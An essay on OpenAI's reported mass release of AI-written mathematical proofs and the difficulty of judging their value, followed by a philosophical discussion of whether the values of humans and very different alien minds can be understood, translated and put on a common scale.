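A computer can sometimes check a mathematical proof, so proofs might seem easier to judge than poems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

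Many of the results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share at 42 per cent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports such code for 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34 per cent. The sources may be counting different things, since Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, also about 42 per cent.

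If the code passes, its conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions. Somebody still has to confirm that it states the problem mathematicians had in mind, and four days after the release Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so. The problem stated in the code can differ from the intended one. In September, OpenAI had published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the proof's Lean code doesn't match the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

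Even a perfect check wouldn't show whether a result was worth having. A computer could verify a million statements like 1 + 1 = 2 in an afternoon, but nobody would want to read them. OpenAI's results are more interesting mainly because people had already decided which questions mattered. Mathematicians had worked on some of the problems for decades, and OpenAI then chose which ones to give the model and which results to publish.

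Mathematicians can sometimes recognise an important result at once. One manuscript makes progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a human who had done this would immediately win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. But AIs may come to share in these judgements. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AIs.

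Solving an open problem may also be less valuable than what people learn while trying. In September, 28 Fields medallists warned that AI companies risked closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. *Slopocalypse*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, similarly treats solved problems as a proxy for new understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas in these papers could do all sorts of new things with them, some practical. He adds that people could leave the understanding to AIs too, if they were happy with that.

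An archive of correct proofs in an abandoned alien city would show that its builders, or their machines, could reason. We would learn more about what they valued from the theorems they chose to prove, especially any that were no use to them.

### What a discovery is worth

If machines make most future discoveries, people may wonder what remains for them to do. The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2025), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, describes growing up believing that making a discovery is one way for a life to go well. Only one person or machine can be first to a discovery, so humans can no longer make the ones that machines reach before them. Quanta Magazine describes the mathematician van Doorn, who decided in 2025 that he should finish his projects soon if he wanted them to be his.

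Lederman has come to think that being first doesn't matter in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think that Fleming's life had gone worse, because his work still relieved enormous suffering on Earth. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as joy, understanding or a cure.

The example is most persuasive for medicine, because Fleming's work has a value to patients that the alien can't take away. A mathematician whose theorem has no use might feel she had lost more. Lederman answers that some understanding is good in itself, even for someone who reaches it second, and the mathematician would still have understood her theorem. By the same standard, a proof that nobody understands or uses has achieved very little so far. This is a problem for some of the new mathematics. Hindustan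 Times describes many of the AI companies' recent papers as almost impenetrable to humans.

Some philosophers treat their subject as a way of life, in which people practise self-examination for its own sake. A machine couldn't do this for them. Lederman thinks philosophy aims at truth as much as physics does, so a machine could find the best arguments first. Each of us would still have to weigh those arguments and make up our own mind.

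Lederman also compares thinking to sport, noting that people kept doing the high jump after others invented aircraft. One reader objected that we watch the high jump to see a human do it, but value art and ideas for the finished work. Lederman replied that people might come to value human thought differently. This has happened in chess, which is more popular than ever although computers have long beaten the best players.

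None of this removes Lederman's grief. In Sellero, the Alpine village where his wife's parents live, the local dialect has separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, but young people no longer speak it. He thinks it reasonable to mourn the dialect even though many people there have better lives than their grandparents did, and he feels much the same about human discovery. He also shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. Lederman can't follow all the best work of his own time, but he understands enough to feel part of it. He wouldn't feel part of work he couldn't understand at all. That would be a real loss to him, but the work would be worth no less to anyone who could understand it.

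## Whether values can be compared across very different minds

Lederman fears that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to us, which would also be a problem for anyone who wants to rank these worlds. If we couldn't understand what the lattice builders care about, it is hard to see how we could call their world better or worse than ours. Even if we understood them, we might be badly placed to judge a life that none of us could lead. And even if we could judge it fairly, we would have no agreed way to convert between the builders' scores and ours.

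Writers tend to call all of this "incommensurability", but these are separate difficulties, and solving one may do nothing for the others.

### Whether we could understand them

Some philosophers hold that people see the world through a conceptual scheme, a system of categories that organises their experience, and that two schemes could differ too much for anyone to translate between them. Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973) that we can't make sense of a scheme wholly unlike ours.

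Suppose the lattice builders exchange long bursts of radio noise. To treat the bursts as speech, we have to credit the builders with beliefs and intentions, because speaking requires both. But we can't credit anyone with complicated beliefs unless we can translate some of what they say. If every attempt at translation failed, we would lose our reason for thinking the noise was speech.

Davidson argues that translation has to begin by assuming that speakers are right about most things, because we have to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time. A friend watches a ketch go by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are sailing boats that differ in where the rear mast stands, so either he has mistaken the boat or he uses the word "yawl" differently from you. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, it is more likely that he uses the word differently.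 Davidson calls the assumption that speakers are mostly right charity, but he thinks we have to make it, because we can't identify a speaker's mistakes until we have a translation that makes him mostly right.

Davidson questions whether an intermediary could show us that an untranslatable language exists. We might be able to translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, while the Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that they were translating it. If they told us so, we would start to doubt our translation of Saturnian.

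If Davidson is right, we could understand the builders well enough to disagree with them. He holds that understanding a speaker requires agreeing with them on most matters, and we might agree with the builders about stars, iron and numbers while disagreeing about whether a lattice is worth a planet. Interpreters also have to work out what a speaker wants, so a creature with no recognisable goals would be very hard to interpret, much harder than one with a single strange goal and a lot of ordinary knowledge.

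Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, thinks there are facts we could never grasp, including facts about other minds. Most bats find their way by sonar. You can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in your mouth, but this tells you only what it would be like for *you* to behave like a bat. We can form a rough idea that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger, without knowing what these are like for the bat. Martians might have the same trouble understanding us. If they concluded that there was nothing in particular it was like to be human, we know they would be wrong, and we would be just as wrong to conclude this about them.

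Nagel answered Davidson directly in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). People whose mental age stays at nine for life can't understand many truths that other adults can, and he supposed there could be beings who surpass us by as much. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that this explains why the idea of truths beyond us is so natural, but doesn't address Davidson's reasons for resisting it. Edward's own example is a child who knows the rules of chess and learns that a player could have forced checkmate in four moves. The players explain how, using only ideas the child already has, but the child will never be able to follow the explanation, however they put it.

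So we could be unable to understand a truth even if our language could express it, and Davidson and Nagel could both be partly right. There might be an accurate English account of the point of the lattice that is too complicated for any human to follow.

How much we need to understand depends on how we judge worlds. A welfarist needs to know whether an experience is good or bad for the creature that has it, and how strongly, but not exactly what it is like. Bernard Williams, reviewing Nagel's book in *A Passion for the Beyond*, calls objectivity a style of understanding that tries to describe a point of view from outside. Such a description may tell the welfarist enough about a bat struggling in a net. But Nagel expects that some conscious life elsewhere won't fit even our most general terms for experience. If the builders have a feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in any sense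 we know, the welfarist can't tell whether it makes their world better or worse. Someone who values friendship for its own sake must also decide whether what the builders do together counts as friendship.

### Whether their word for "good" means ours

Suppose we have translated most of the builders' language and come to the word "vell". They use it to praise one another and to decide what to do, and they apply it mostly to lattices. It isn't obvious whether we should translate it as "good".

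The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that two people can use the same word to refer to different things. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes isn't H₂O. Most readers judge that "water" refers to a different substance there. If a visitor from Earth says that water is H₂O and a native says it isn't, they don't really disagree, because they are talking about different substances.

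Some moral realists think moral words refer to whatever natural properties guide our use of them, as "water" refers to H₂O. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that this turns realism into relativism. Their best-known example is a moral version of Twin Earth. In the version that *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) describes, we praise or blame an act according to whether it maximises happiness, while the twins go by whether it obeys Kant's categorical imperative (roughly, whether you could want everyone to act on the same rule). The theory implies that "right" refers to one property when we use it and another when the twins do. But if we said that lying to save a life was right and the twins said it was wrong, most people would think we disagreed.

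Levy argues in *Moore on Twin Earth* that the example fails to refute this kind of realism. Other philosophers accept that the two communities disagree, but explain this by saying the communities' words share part of their meaning even though they refer to different properties.

If we do disagree with the twins, "vell" might mean "good", even though the builders apply it to nothing we would call good, because the two words have the same job. The philosopher Matti Eklund calls this job a word's normative role. According to a review of his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the role might include settling what to do and accompanying criticism of people who do otherwise. If "vell" only described good moves in a game the builders enjoyed, it wouldn't conflict with anything we believe about what is good.

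Eklund worries that two words might have the same role but refer to different properties. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), he uses "ought\*" for a rival to our "ought". It might be true both that we ought to leave a planet alone and that we ought\* to turn it into a lattice. We can't settle the matter by asking which word to use, since we will probably find that we ought to use ours, while the lattice's builders will find that they ought\* to use theirs.

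This is a serious problem for what Eklund calls ardent realism, roughly the view that reality itself favours some ways of valuing and acting over others. An ardent realist has to explain why words with the same role must refer to the same thing. If they must, then we and the builders are talking about the same thing, and at least one of us is mistaken about it. Somebody who judges only by human reflected values can say that the lattice is vell but not good, and feel no contradiction. But she has then given only the human verdict, without comparing it with the builders'.

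### Whether we are in a position to judge

In "The Truth in Relativism" (1975), Williams distinguished between ways of life that are real options for us and those that aren't. A real option is one we could take up without losing our grip on reality or deceiving ourselves on a large scale. Nobody today could live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. Williams thought there was little point in calling such remote ways of life right or wrong, because the judgement has no connection with how we might live. He later allowed that we might still ask whether past societies were just.

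We couldn't live as the lattice builders do without becoming very different creatures, but we might one day have to decide whether they get a galaxy. When the choice between their world and ours is real, remoteness is a poor reason to refuse to compare the two, even if we can't live in both, though it is a good reason not to criticize builders who died a billion years ago. Williams himself accepted in *The Human Prejudice* that humans who faced powerful aliens would have to take sides.

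John Stuart Mill suggested in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one clearly preferred by nearly everyone who knows both. He discounted a pig's disagreement with Socrates because the pig knows only its own side. Nobody has yet experienced both a human life and an alien one. But suppose surgeons turned 100 human volunteers into builders and 100 builders into humans, and 95 of the former humans were glad they changed but only 30 of the former builders were. This would seem to be evidence that the builders' life is better, unless builders cannot feel regret.

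Mill faced a similar difficulty over people who know the higher pleasures but give them up for lower ones. He thought they had already lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones. He may have been right about some, but anyone can use this reply to dismiss a witness they disagree with.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a deeper problem for such witnesses in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it tell you that their new life is wonderful and that no human could understand it. The change would teach you things you couldn't learn any other way, but it would also change what you care about. A volunteer might score human life at 8 and the builders' life at 2 before her operation, and at 3 and 9 afterwards. She needn't have made a mistake either time. Averaging her scores gives both lives 5.5, but this assumes that a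 point meant the same to her before and after.

Hoel goes further than Williams or Paul, arguing in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that our ethics becomes less certain as beings become less like ordinary humans, until it doesn't apply at all. He thinks a single murder would be nothing, "not even a sneeze", to a mind the size of a planet or to a digital mind that can copy itself endlessly, and that judging such beings by our ethics is as absurd as judging lions by it.

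The reasons behind our rule against killing still apply to a digital mind, even though the rule itself may be little use. If the mind saves a copy every hour and someone destroys the running version 50 minutes after the last save, it loses 50 minutes of memory, much as a patient might after sedation. If someone destroys every copy, it loses its whole future. We object to murder largely because it takes away a future the victim wanted, which also explains why destroying every copy is so much worse than destroying the running version.

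Hoel himself makes moral judgements about inhuman futures, as when he fears that merging people into one mind might amount to murdering billions. He could answer that he is judging only what humans would lose, which we can judge without understanding what would replace it. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the replacement's value out of the comparison.

### Putting two scales into common units

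Numbers that represent someone's preferences have no natural unit. If you are indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of coffee or water, tea lies halfway between the other two on your scale. We could score coffee, tea and water as 10, 5 and 0, or as 1,000, 500 and 0, and both sets would describe your preferences equally well. A builder's 10 and a human's 10 therefore needn't mean the same thing.

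One solution would be to find something that both sides value and assume that they value it equally. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show that this can give one side nearly all the influence. Total utilitarianism judges a world by its people's total welfare, and average utilitarianism judges it by their average welfare. Suppose the two views value an extra unit of welfare equally in a world with one inhabitant. In a world of eight billion people, giving one person an extra unit is then worth 1 on the total view and one eight-billionth on the average view, so the total view wins almost every dispute about population. If we assume instead that they value the extra unit equally in a world with an unimaginably large population, the average view wins almost every time. Using something we shared with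 aliens, such as an hour of pain, as the common measure could have a similarly lopsided result.

Normalisation puts two scales into common units by making some statistical feature of them equal. One method divides each side's scores by their range, the gap between the highest and lowest. Another divides them by their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average.

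The table uses invented scores for the four baseline worlds. The aliens in it love wild places and like untouched nature as much as a world they run, so they aren't the lattice builders.

| World | Humans' score | Aliens' score | Total after dividing by range | Total after dividing by standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-run | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.64 |
| Alien-run | 2 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.58 |
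| Untouched | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.10 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human-run world is 8 points better on the humans' scale and 9 points worse on the aliens', so it ranks higher if a human point is worth more than 9/8, or 1.125, alien points. Both ranges are 10, so dividing by the range makes a human point equal to an alien point, and the alien-run world ranks higher. The standard deviations are 4.12 for the humans and 4.76 for the aliens, whose scores cluster near the top and the bottom. Dividing by these makes a human point worth about 1.16 alien points, so the human-run world ranks higher.

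MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the standard deviation because they want each side to have an equal say. A side that gives every world the same score has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a side's influence by how far its scores are from being all the same. If we treat the scores as a point in space and use ordinary straight-line distance, equal influence means equal standard deviations. If we measure distance by the largest gap alone, it means equal ranges. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which measure of distance seems right, and we can't settle that by mathematics alone.

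They also object that normalising by range gives too much power to anyone who sorts everything into two categories. Their example is Sophie, who is 99 per cent sure of a version of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a moral view that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If she normalises by range, a lie is as bad on the strict view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so her 1 per cent confidence in the strict view is enough to rule out lying. A civilisation that cared only whether a world contained a lattice would get the same unfair advantage over people who see many degrees of good and bad.

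The standard deviation has a problem too. If we remove untouched nature from the table, where it came third by both methods, the alien-run world overtakes the human-run one by 2.69 to 2.54. It seems odd that this choice should depend on whether we list a third world that nobody is going to pick. Stuart Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that every normalisation has this fault unless it lets one side dictate the result or sometimes picks a world that both sides think is worse than another.

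He adds that no such method is safe against lying either. If the humans in the table falsely claimed that the alien-run world was worth 0 to them, the human-run world would win by range, 1.1 to 1.0.

MacAskill and colleagues would rather normalise across all the choices an agent might ever face, giving more weight to the likelier ones. This prevents a method from recommending A over B, B over C and then C over A in three separate choices. It also lets a decision matter more to one side than the other. But we would have to know roughly how the aliens would score every world that might ever be at stake, which is far more than we are likely to find out.

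Even a method without these faults might not show which world is better. Normalisation could be a claim about how two scales really compare, or only a fair way to reach a decision when they can't be compared. The paper leaves this open, and its authors disagree about whether equal say is relevant to how scales really compare. Fairness seems to matter more for aliens than for moral theories, since we can't treat a theory unfairly. But if the aliens are moral patients, it isn't clear why the whole species should get one say, as in the table, rather than each alien getting as much say as each human.

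### Not comparable, or not yet known

Perhaps we keep failing to rank two worlds because neither is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang defends an argument that they aren't equally good either. Suppose the human-run world and an alien-run world seem evenly matched, and we then improve the human-run world very slightly by sparing one child a toothache. If the two worlds had been exactly equal, this would make the human-run world better than the alien one. Most of us wouldn't think it did, so the worlds can't have been equal.

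This is called the small-improvement argument. Some philosophers conclude from it that the two things can't be compared at all. Chang thinks they may be "on a par", which means that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter, so those two are comparable. She then imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang doubts that such a small step could separate a painter who is comparable with Mozart from one who isn't. Her critics point out that the same reasoning would show that removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap.

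Ignorance can look just like incomparability. If two sealed boxes each hold an unknown amount up to £1,000 and somebody adds a pound to one, you still can't say which holds more, even though the amounts are comparable. So unless we already know everything relevant about two worlds, the toothache example can't show that they aren't equal. We might know enough about two drinks we have just tasted, but we know very little about alien civilisations.

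If we have to choose between worlds and are only unsure whether the inhabitants of one are conscious, we can weigh both possibilities by their probabilities or try to find out more. Neither helps if the worlds are incomparable even when we know all the facts.

People who accept incomparability also have to be careful when they make a series of choices. Suppose you think it is fine to choose either the human-run world or the alien-run world, whether or not a child in the human-run world has a toothache. You might exchange the human-run world without the toothache for the alien-run world, and then exchange that for the human-run world with the toothache. Each exchange seemed permissible, but a child now has a toothache for no reason. You can avoid this by refusing the second exchange, but then what you may choose depends on what you had before.

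Many disagreements about alien-run worlds concern facts we don't yet know, such as whether anyone there would be conscious and what the workers' lives would be like. Even if we learned all of this, people could still disagree about how much friendship a great work of art is worth. We can't tell how often that kind of disagreement would prevent us from ranking these worlds until we know much more about them.

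### Comparisons that need no common unit

Some rankings in the table stay the same whether a human point is worth a thousandth of an alien point or a thousand alien points. The human-run and alien-run worlds rank above the empty one on both scales. The alien-run world also ranks above untouched nature, because humans prefer it and the aliens like the two equally.

For the remaining comparisons, a rough conversion rate may be enough. The human-run world beats untouched nature if a human point is worth more than 0.9 alien points, and it beats the alien-run world if a human point is worth more than 1.125. Knowing only that a human point is worth between 2 and 50 alien points would therefore give us the whole ranking. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen called this kind of approach partial comparability. He pointed out that we don't need an exact scale to know that the Romans lost more than Nero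 gained when Rome burned.

We can also use this method for practical questions. Suppose two civilisations claim the same 1,000 galaxies. A war would destroy a tenth of them and give each side an even chance of winning all the rest, so each would get 450 on average. Dividing the galaxies equally would give each side 500 for certain. The division is better on both scales, however little the two sides understand each other, unless one of them would rather gamble on getting nearly everything.

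People who disagree about the best world may still agree on a better starting point. Forethought calls one such starting point "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably have a very low risk of extinction, room for many moral views, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. Many humans could prefer this to a fight over the final goal, but lattice builders who already knew what they wanted might not.

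We are more likely to agree with the builders about suffering they cause by accident. Suppose their workers feel pain, but they could make the same lattice just as easily with workers who don't. Making it without pain would be better by our values and better for the workers, and the builders would lose nothing.

Someone who wanted others to suffer, like Street's Caligula, would still rank the painful lattice higher. If a comparison has to hold on every possible scale, we can make hardly any, so we have to exclude some scales as implausible. Excluding Caligula's is a moral judgement, but humans who disagree about almost everything else could agree on it, and so could the builders.
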